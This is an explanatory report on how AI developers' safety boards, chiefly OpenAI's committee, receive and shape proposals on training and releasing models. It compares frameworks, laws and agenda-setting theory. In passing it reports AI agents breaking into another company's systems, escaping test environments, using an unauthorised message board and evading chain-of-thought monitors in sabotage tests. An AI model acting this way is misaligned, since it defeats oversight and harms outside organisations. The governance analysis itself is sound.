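# How AI developers' safety boards receive and shape the proposals they consider

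## What a safety board is and how a proposal reaches it

A safety board is a group of directors, usually a committee of a company's board, that oversees the company's safety decisions. At a company that builds advanced AI, those decisions include whether to continue training a model, let employees use it in their work, or release it to customers. Directors seldom initiate these decisions. Employees test the model, a group of staff and executives weighs the results and recommends a course of action, the company's leadership decides, and the directors oversee that decision. By the time a proposal reaches the directors, other people have usually chosen which risks to measure, which safeguards to offer, and what to recommend.

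### One release, from test results to directors

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public record covers the testing fairly fully but includes almost nothing about what the directors did. In August, the company had said that Astra might reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the higher of two danger levels in its published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model meets that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By then, OpenAI was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and it planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

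OpenAI published the evaluators' evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the evaluators built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it built an attack that broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. That threshold had been theoretical until then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

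Under OpenAI's rules, evidence of this kind goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), its executive safety group. In a summary of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the SAG draws its members from across the company, evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations, and makes recommendations to leadership. OpenAI has said that the group may support deployment or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), OpenAI's safety board, oversees the decision.

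OpenAI announced that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that it now believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It said only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. It then released Astra on 3 September.

The steps between the test results and the announcement are an inference from the general rules. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which was published on the day of release, mentions the SAG or the SSC, so outsiders cannot tell from them what the SAG recommended, whether leadership changed it, or when the directors heard of it. In an update on its safety and security practices, OpenAI wrote that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model from 2024. That statement leaves open how long the directors had, what else they saw, and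 whether they could still have changed the outcome. Zico Kolter, the professor of computer science who chairs the SSC, told an interviewer that the committee can ask for a release to be delayed until certain mitigations are in place. He would not say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025).

### Directors, executives and the papers between them

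A board of directors is a small group with legal responsibility for how an organisation is run. It sets broad strategy, supervises the executives and can replace the chief executive. Executives, such as the chief executive and the head of research, run the company full time. The chief executive commonly sits on the board too, and other executives sometimes do.

Boards hand much of their detailed work, such as accounts or executive pay, to small committees of directors. A committee may have the power to decide, or only to advise the other directors. When OpenAI (2024) formed the SSC in May 2024, it asked the committee to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, and five of the company's technical and policy experts were also members, including the chief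 scientist and the head of security. Several members therefore took part in making the safety decisions that the committee was meant to oversee. Altman left the committee later that year, and by November 2025 it consisted of Kolter and three other directors. Directors who are not executives are more independent of management, but their distance from it also means they know less about what is happening inside the company.

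Most such directors work part time. They have other jobs, may serve on several boards, and meet only a limited number of times. They do not sit in on the testing of a model and could not repeat it themselves. They read a set of papers before the meeting and can question the people who wrote them. Directors who approve a company's accounts are in much the same position, except that a large company must also pay an outside auditor to check the figures. For an AI model, the people who understand the evidence best are usually the ones who built the model, tested it or want to release it, and the directors are supposed to judge their work.

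Any summary leaves out most of the evidence, so the choice of what to include matters even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI's public documents on Astra show how much that choice can affect a reader's judgement. On 1 September the company listed chain-of-thought monitoring among its protections, meaning a system that checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour. Two days later it reported in the *Safety overview* that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had promised more detail at launch and the finding came largely from tests in which staff told the model to escape detection. But a reader with only the earlier document would have trusted the monitors more than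 a reader with both.

In one test, OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies the model. The revision explained how the test related to Astra's training and warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A director who saw the zero without that warning could easily have assumed that the result would hold elsewhere. It is not public whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had these caveats before the release.

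### Three bodies that are easily mistaken for a safety board

An executive safety group, such as the SAG, consists of employees and executives, although the name "advisory group" suggests a panel of outsiders. Its members work at the company every day and can look at raw results and speak to the people who ran the tests, so they normally know far more about a model than any director. They also report, directly or through their managers, to the leaders who receive their advice and can reject it. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it was creating the SAG to help both leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. The group is therefore one of the directors' main sources of analysis, but it is also part of the organisation they oversee.

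An outside advisory council consists of experts whom a company invites from outside. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that OpenAI plans to create one, a Frontier Risk Council that would bring experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners into close collaboration with its teams. Members of such councils may be franker than employees and know their subject better than directors do. But they generally have no vote, and they depend on the company for what they see and which questions they consider. If the company disregards their advice, they can complain or resign, whereas a dissatisfied safety board can hold up the decision, at least where its rules allow.

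A joint review board belongs to two companies, typically a developer and a partner that builds the developer's models into its own products. Microsoft and OpenAI created one called the Deployment Safety Board. Such a board gets its authority from an agreement between the companies and can review only the models and uses that the agreement covers. Its members represent businesses that may both want the product on the market, or that may disagree about who bears the risk. The board's approval does not relieve directors of their duty to their own organisation, and a model could pass a joint review without any director having looked at it.

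It is more useful to ask who appoints a body's members, whom they report to, and what happens if they say no than to go by its title. Companies have used "board", "council" and "committee" for all four kinds of body.

### What a proposal asks for

A proposal is a request to train, use internally or release a model under stated safeguards, or to change the rules for doing so. For Astra, OpenAI announced a plan to offer the model widely, have it refuse harmful cyber requests, monitor its actions for signs that it was exceeding its instructions, and give testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions before anyone else. A director could object to any one of those terms and still favour a release. But if the board's papers include only two options, that package or an indefinite delay, the director must either accept the disputed term or support the delay.

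Proposals are judged against a safety framework, a company's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required and the people who decide. A company may have more than one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as its formal document under California's frontier AI law and as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI continues to use. However precise such rules are about capabilities, they leave much to judgement about safeguards. Evaluators could demonstrate whether Astra could build a working attack, but they could not measure whether its safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk. A second opinion from directors can matter most on questions of this second kind.

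A developer can make the judgement easier to inspect by writing a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Besides presenting test results, its writers must explain why the results support the conclusion. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of attempts to trick the model into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the figure does not show that a release is safe. A safety case would also have to explain what stops the other 8.5% from leading to serious harm. Separate software might block the answer, for example, or the company might catch the user in time. The safety case would then have to give evidence that these further defences do not fail on the same requests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that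 developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult while each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

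The decisions that may come before directors fall at different points in a model's life. In late 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and Astra raised questions at each of them:

- **Continued training.** OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. A model that can attack other systems may do so before any customer has touched it.
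- **Internal use.** Employees could not use Astra widely as a coding agent until it had passed a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, and had gone through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards.
- **Release.** Here the company must settle when outsiders get the model, which of them get its riskier functions, and under what monitoring.
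- **Changes to the framework.** In 2025 OpenAI reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical, and required safeguards during development only for the higher of them.

Release decisions attract the most attention because they involve a product and a date. A change to the framework can have a wider effect because it determines which later findings require the company to act. If OpenAI had set the Critical threshold higher in 2025, the same test results in 2026 might not have required it to protect Astra during development. Directors who review every release closely but spend little time on the framework would be applying a standard they had never properly examined.

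Directors' influence over any of these decisions depends on three things. The first is who shapes the board's debate by controlling the agenda and drafting material before the meeting. The second is what directors need to know to test a proposal, and how much of that they can learn from someone other than the people proposing it. The third is what authority, independence and time they need to act if they find that the proposal is not good enough.

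## Who proposes, who decides and who reviews under company rules

Other large AI developers divide the work between employees, executives and directors in broadly the same way as OpenAI, although some give directors no stated part. The companies differ more in whether directors hear of a proposal before or after the decision, and whether they get the evidence automatically or have to ask for it. OpenAI has published a detailed procedure and revised it, so outsiders can see how its rules on both points changed. These texts show what people at OpenAI may or must do, but are much weaker evidence of what anyone did.

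### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest full public version. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an earlier safeguards document already covers the risk. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, internal agents that substantially extend what the company's systems can do, and large changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies, and a deployment that falls outside it skips all the later steps.

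At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on each covered model and put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI does not state which team writes it or who signs it. The SAG may choose to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

The SAG can then find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is slower and more expensive work, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. The SAG is supposed to weigh all the evidence, not just the scores, and to consider how far the tests can be trusted. It also approves the threat models on which the tests are based, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

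If safeguards are needed, OpenAI staff compile a second document, the Safeguards Report. It should cover:

- the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched to the protections against it
- evidence of how well those protections work
- the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place
- any notable limits of the information

The last item could be the most useful to a director, because the people making the case must write down its weak points. But the framework requires them to write this report for the SAG, and OpenAI did not commit to passing it on to directors.

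After reading both reports, the SAG may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend different conditions or stronger safeguards that would be enough. It also considers what other developers have already released, since a model adds less danger if an equally capable one is already available. The listed options do not include recommending against release outright. A member who believed that no available safeguard would be enough could presumably argue for that, and OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous models does require a halt in some circumstances. Still, the procedure steers the group towards finding terms for release, and OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

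Leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, so the SAG cannot block a decision by delaying. Leadership appoints the SAG members who advise it for one-year terms and picks the group's chair, who makes any decision the group needs to make.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI set no deadline for leadership to tell the SSC about a proposal, and listed no documents that the committee receives without asking. Leadership could therefore tell the committee about a release before launch or, on a permissive reading, after it, and still comply with the framework.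 The wording suggests that directors act after leadership, because they can't review or reverse a decision that hasn't been made, but it doesn't rule out an earlier briefing.

A separate commitment partly fills that gap. In September 2024 OpenAI adopted recommendations from the SSC's 90-day review, including one on independent governance for safety and security, under which company leadership was to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI did not include this commitment in the decision procedure it published seven months later, and a briefing by leadership is not the same as receiving the two reports.

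If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, staff can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. Here too, OpenAI included no step for telling directors. The omission does little harm when the response is to shut something down, since directors can still review that decision a day later. It matters more when executives keep a system running with a partial fix, because the company has already run the risk by the time directors hear of it.

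The procedure is least detailed for continued training. Both reports are tied to a planned deployment. For a model still in development, OpenAI says only that it will choose a suitable point to apply the framework if its forecasts justify it, and it leaves the SAG to decide when a model nearing the Critical level needs a deep dive. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the table that contains this rule does not identify who sets that standard.

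### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, gave directors a more definite place. The Preparedness team ran the tests, drafted a monthly report and sent it to the SAG, leadership and the board of directors. The SAG's chair, leadership or the board could change how often the report came. Anyone who wanted to alter the framework had to submit a case with the proposed new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The SAG's chair forwarded each case to leadership, with a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them, and also shared it with the board. The rules therefore allowed directors to see a proposal while leadership was still considering it.

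Under the 2023 text, directors were also to receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask". Leadership had to consult the board on appointments to the SAG. Qualified outsiders were to audit the test results on a schedule set by the SAG, or when leadership or the board requested it. The company was to hold a safety drill at least once a year.

The 2025 version omits most of this. It drops the monthly report, the automatic sharing of cases, the promise to provide documents without a request, the consultation on appointments and the board's express right to call for an audit. Outside testing now takes place if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. In February 2025, OpenAI still described the Preparedness team as the group that identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities, but the framework it published two months later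 did not mention the team.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised clearer guidance on how the company would "evaluate, govern, and disclose" its safeguards. The new framework is better in some respects. The Safeguards Report has required contents, the executive who accepts the residual risk is identifiable, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. But the framework's change log has twelve entries, including one on governance and one on dropping the safety drills, and none mentions the documents that directors used to receive by right. OpenAI may have kept sending them out of habit, or replaced them with briefings to the SSC, which did not exist in 2023. Either way, directors lost their written entitlement to the documents, so an executive who stopped sending them would no longer be breaking a published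 rule.

OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework adds little about directors' role in release decisions. Staff must record, with advice from the SAG and, where available, outside experts, why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 procedure for details of who decides. Its plan for safety incidents provides for telling "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, the authorities, but does not mention directors.

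The 2026 document is more specific about changes to its own text. The SAG, the general counsel, the head of Preparedness and several other executives may propose a change. Directors are not on that list, although nothing stops them from asking for one. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates are then presented to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes the changes with its reasons within 30 days. Although the passage is headed "Update and approval process", it doesn't specify who approves updates. It is also unclear whether the SSC sees an update before it takes effect.

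Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the usual process, in which the SAG reviews the proposal and leadership decides. OpenAI can also relax its safeguard requirements without changing the framework's text if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It may do so only if it discloses the change publicly, the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI did not specify who makes that judgement or whether directors must be told first.

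### The rewrite of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out in the document, much of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring that accompanied the rewrite at about 20%. Whoever approves the new text will decide how much such overhead the company accepts for every later model.

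OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by mid-November. When it designated Astra a Critical model on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its framework. Its *Safety* page lists no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, though it could have published one elsewhere or adopted one internally.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. If the old text was still in force, OpenAI missed that target, and the rule about halting development until a Critical standard existed applied to Astra. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so OpenAI had evidently worked some out, but it set them out in an announcement about one model rather than in a published revision of the framework.

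Who now drafts the reports is in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounted that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained. Under the 2023 rules, disbanding the team would have left a visible gap, because the team was responsible for the monthly report to directors. The 2025 rules let OpenAI move the work to any group of employees without amending them.

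In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, and that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and are overseen by the SSC. In 2023 the SAG was responsible for assessing every case it received, and in 2025 for making recommendations on every deployment the framework covered. "May" could mean that only some determinations now go to the group. It could also be loose wording in a post for general readers, which doesn't amend the framework. The second reading seems more likely, because leadership has been free to decide without the SAG since 2023. But if the rewritten framework also says "may", a step that staff once had to take will have become optional, and directors could no longer assume that the SAG had examined whatever reached them.

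### What other developers have written down

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria, which its researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped under four headings, including risk governance. The rules below come from 2025 editions. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced the one described here, so the rules show the range of designs more reliably than they show what binds each company now.

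Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, directors were told of a decision to proceed with a model after executives had made it but before the release. Staff first wrote a report on whether the model had reached a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided. If they chose to proceed, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. They also had to share the report and the feedback on it from inside and outside the company, so directors received the objections together with the case in favour. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, whereas at OpenAI leadership approves them.

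Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper than OpenAI's 2025 arrangement, though how much stronger depends on details Anthropic left open. The policy did not require the board to agree, and it set no minimum time between informing the board and going ahead, so an hour's notice would have satisfied it.

Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The bodies it gave as examples, such as the AGI Safety Council, consist of people inside Google. Unlike OpenAI's SAG, they make decisions, but they are executive safety groups, not boards of directors. The framework gave no role to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

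Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 required staff to send capability assessments to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, with a recommendation arguing that the safeguards were adequate and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Those officers or their delegates made the final decision. They also had to judge whether staff had made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. Microsoft placed the process under its ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight, which gives directors a general right to examine the process but no role in individual release decisions.

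Neither Meta nor xAI described a role for directors in deciding on a release. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assessed a model, and a leadership team could then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 made individual employees, called risk owners, responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Directors at both companies can still use their general legal powers, which don't depend on a safety document, but to do so they have to know that there is something to ask about.

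### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. As OpenAI described it in 2023, either company needed the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4, and one company's chief executive could not grant that approval alone. None of the other procedures described here combines approval before deployment with this limit on the chief executive.

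The arrangement's weakness was that it covered only deployment, so neither company had a say over whether the other should continue training a dangerous model. The board's voting rules do not appear to be public, so it is unclear what happened if the two companies disagreed.

It is unclear whether the board still operates. OpenAI did not mention it in the 2025 Preparedness Framework or the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. A joint body could exist under a private contract without appearing in either document. But if the two documents fully describe how OpenAI approves a release, the board has no part in the process.

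### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes. The developer chooses those practices, and the law does not require a safety board or directors' consent before release. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

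OpenAI makes an operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the law. The law has made these documents more binding, which may also make them vaguer, because a company that must obey whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. A rule that the SSC receives both reports five days before each release would be easy to break and easy for a regulator to check. A rule requiring only "visibility into processes" would be harder to break and harder to check.

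Regulators can also use older laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. No court has ruled on these allegations. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board the SSC sits, so the case could produce evidence of what the foundation's directors knew.

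The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into how a company should organise itself. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025. Companies that follow the code can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. This would normally go to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
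- **Ownership** of the risks, which falls to executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or products.
- **Support and monitoring**, under at least one executive who does not run those activities.
- **Assurance**, meaning a check on whether the whole system works, by an internal auditor or an outside assessor who reports to the overseeing body.

OpenAI's published procedure does not separate risk ownership from risk monitoring. Under the Preparedness Framework, a single executive makes the release decision, accepts the remaining risk and appoints the group that assesses it. The code allows that executive to decide, but calls for someone else at a senior level to monitor how the risks are managed, and for an auditor to tell the board whether the arrangement works. It does not require directors to approve a release, so a company could assign all four responsibilities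 and still tell its board only after the release.

In the EU, OpenAI gives oversight to the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is formally the provider of its models there. The public document leaves out who holds the other three responsibilities, although the fuller framework that it summarises may assign them. The Irish directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI refers them to a release procedure that was written for the SSC and the parent board. That procedure gives the Irish directors no right to receive a report or reverse a decision. Unless the fuller framework gives them more authority, they must oversee decisions that others make in California without either right.

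### The rules side by side

The table compares the companies' written rules. "Not stated" means the document does not cover the point, though the company may well have a settled practice.

| Rules | Who drafts | Who decides | When directors act | What directors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness team; the SAG's chair adds draft next steps | Chief executive or designee | Informed while leadership decides; may reverse afterwards | Monthly report, each case, and other documents without asking |
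| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Team not stated; the SAG writes the recommendation | Chief executive or designee | Not stated; the wording suggests afterwards | "Visibility into processes"; reports on request |
| OpenAI, changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The SAG or listed executives propose; the legal department runs the process | Not stated | Not stated | Material updates, "for oversight" |
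| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Informed after the decision and before the company proceeds; approve changes to the policy | The decision, the capability report and feedback on it |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not stated | Internal governance councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
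| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | General oversight; no timing given | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated; risk owners handle particular dangers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Deployment Safety Board, from 2021 | Not stated | The joint board, before deployment | Not stated | Not stated |

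## Control of the agenda

Agenda control is power over which questions and options reach a board, and when. Directors who can stop a release may still have little influence over it if they never hear of a problem, see only one plan, or see that plan the night before launch. Executives may use this power deliberately, but more often they use it without much thought, because someone has to decide what is worth a director's time. The wording of the evidence for each item is a separate influence, which can sway directors even when the agenda is fair.

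### Keeping a question off the table

The simplest way to control an agenda is to leave something out, which can happen without any intent to hide it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed soon afterwards.

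Employees made a safety decision at each of these points. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard of any of them before the attack. An engineer who believes a test can safely continue has no particular reason to tell a director about it, so directors get no chance to question that judgment.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its Safety and Security Committee oversees "major model releases", so whoever decides whether a release is major also decides whether the committee looks at it.

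A company can take this choice away from its staff with an automatic trigger, a rule that sends a matter to the board whenever a stated event occurs, such as a model crossing a danger threshold or an agent leaving its test environment. Deciding how sensitive to make the trigger is difficult. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A few part-time directors could easily miss the serious cases if staff had to write a full paper on every one, but requiring staff to report only "serious" cases would let them decide what directors hear again.

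A sensible compromise would be to give directors a short log of every incident and call a meeting only when an incident meets a factual test, such as an agent reaching another organisation's systems. Whether an agent got onto the internet is harder to dispute than whether an incident was serious. But the test works only for incidents that somebody has noticed. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A meeting triggered by the attack would have come too late, but one triggered by the earlier server crash might have brought directors in before the evaluations resumed.

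### Choosing the options

When a question does reach the board, the people who write the options can shape the answer even if every director votes freely. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the standard account of this, the agenda-setter model, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to explain votes on public spending. In a typical case, a school superintendent proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level set by law, which may be zero. Residents who would prefer a moderate budget will approve a large one if the alternative is no money for schools.

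The same reasoning applies to a release decision. Suppose directors most want ten more weeks of testing and executives want two, and each side prefers outcomes nearer its own figure. The executives make one offer, which the board can only accept or refuse. The result depends on the default, meaning what happens if the board refuses. If the default is *d* weeks of testing, directors will accept an offer of *x* weeks whenever

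|*x* − 10| ≤ |*d* − 10|,

that is, whenever the offer is at least as close to ten weeks as the default is. The executives then choose the acceptable offer closest to two.

If refusing a proposal means immediate release, directors who want the model held for ten weeks will accept the two weeks that executives want, because two is closer to ten than zero is. If refusal instead holds the model for 14 weeks, executives must offer at least six. Directors would reject five weeks because it is five short of what they want, while 14 is only four over.

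| If the board refuses, testing lasts | Offers the board would accept | What executives offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks (immediate release) | 0 to 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 5 to 15 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 10 weeks only | 10 weeks |
| 14 weeks | 6 to 14 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 18 weeks | 2 to 18 weeks | 2 weeks |

Both sides' preferences stay the same throughout the table. The directors always want ten weeks, but they get from two to ten depending on a rule that someone may have written years earlier.

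The table also shows a problem with keeping a model on hold unless directors approve its release. A default of an 18-week hold gets the board no more testing than a default of immediate release, because directors will accept two weeks of testing to avoid so long a delay. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about proposals to make US government agencies justify each programme's whole budget from zero every few years. Legislators would be unwilling to let an important programme lapse, so the agency running it could demand more money.

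A safety board would probably mind missing tests more than extra delay, so a long hold is less of a threat to it. If each missing week of testing bothers directors twice as much as each extra week of delay, directors facing a 14-week hold would accept no less than eight weeks of testing, and the hold would have to last 26 weeks before they would accept two. Still, a company that wants refusal to be a real option should give the hold a fixed length and set a date for the next vote. Directors are more likely to refuse a bad proposal if refusing doesn't seem to mean cancelling the product.

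A right to amend matters more than any of these defaults. If directors can change the executives' figure before they vote, they replace it with ten weeks, but they can do this only if the proposal reaches them. When the default is immediate release, executives submit nothing, because zero weeks is closer than ten to the two they want. They do submit a proposal when the default is a 14-week hold, because they prefer ten weeks to 14. The right to amend therefore needs to be combined with either a hold or an automatic trigger.

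Oregon changed the default budget for school districts in 1987. Before then, many districts faced a very low or zero budget if voters rejected a proposal. From 1987 to 1990, they could at least keep the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Voters in a school referendum know much less about one another than directors do and can't question the superintendent, so the study is better evidence that defaults matter than of how much they would matter in a boardroom.

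OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Leadership decides when the model meets that condition, so the release can go ahead unless directors refuse it. This favours executives who want less testing, because directors who want more have to find out in time and step in.

The weeks example simplifies by treating the board as one person, allowing one vote, and assuming that executives know exactly what directors will accept. Rosenthal himself later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process (Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*). The model helps show which rules matter, but it can't predict how many weeks a real committee would get.

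### Choosing the moment

Executives can also choose when to seek the board's approval. If they ask very early, directors may have too little evidence to support an objection. If they ask late, the company may have promised customers a date, and each promise makes it harder for the board to refuse. A three-week test that would have caused no trouble months earlier will delay the launch if a director requests it two days beforehand.

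OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that it was a Critical model. That would be far too little time for directors starting from nothing, but they may have known about the result much earlier. There is some evidence that the SSC hears of releases in time to affect them. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that members had many times asked for information or more data before their "final review", and that this had delayed models. On this point the committee's practice seems better than OpenAI's published rules.

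A minimum notice period would entitle directors to receive the complete papers a fixed number of days before they had to decide. The period would need to start again if executives changed the proposal substantially. Otherwise, they could meet the deadline with a rough draft and send the final plan the night before. Staff would also need an exception for emergencies, but the company should limit it to steps that reduce risk, such as shutting a system down, and should not treat a launch date it chose itself as an emergency.

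Advance notice helps directors less when the company has already made promises. If executives have announced a date, having the papers for ten days gives directors more time to read but doesn't make it easier to refuse. Directors could instead see the testing plan before the company sets the date, when asking for another test would cause little disruption.

### Do executives who set the agenda control the outcome?

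When executives and the board want different things, executives can still get most of what they want without overruling anyone if directors can choose only among the options executives give them, and if the consequences of refusing are bad enough that directors will accept a proposal they dislike.

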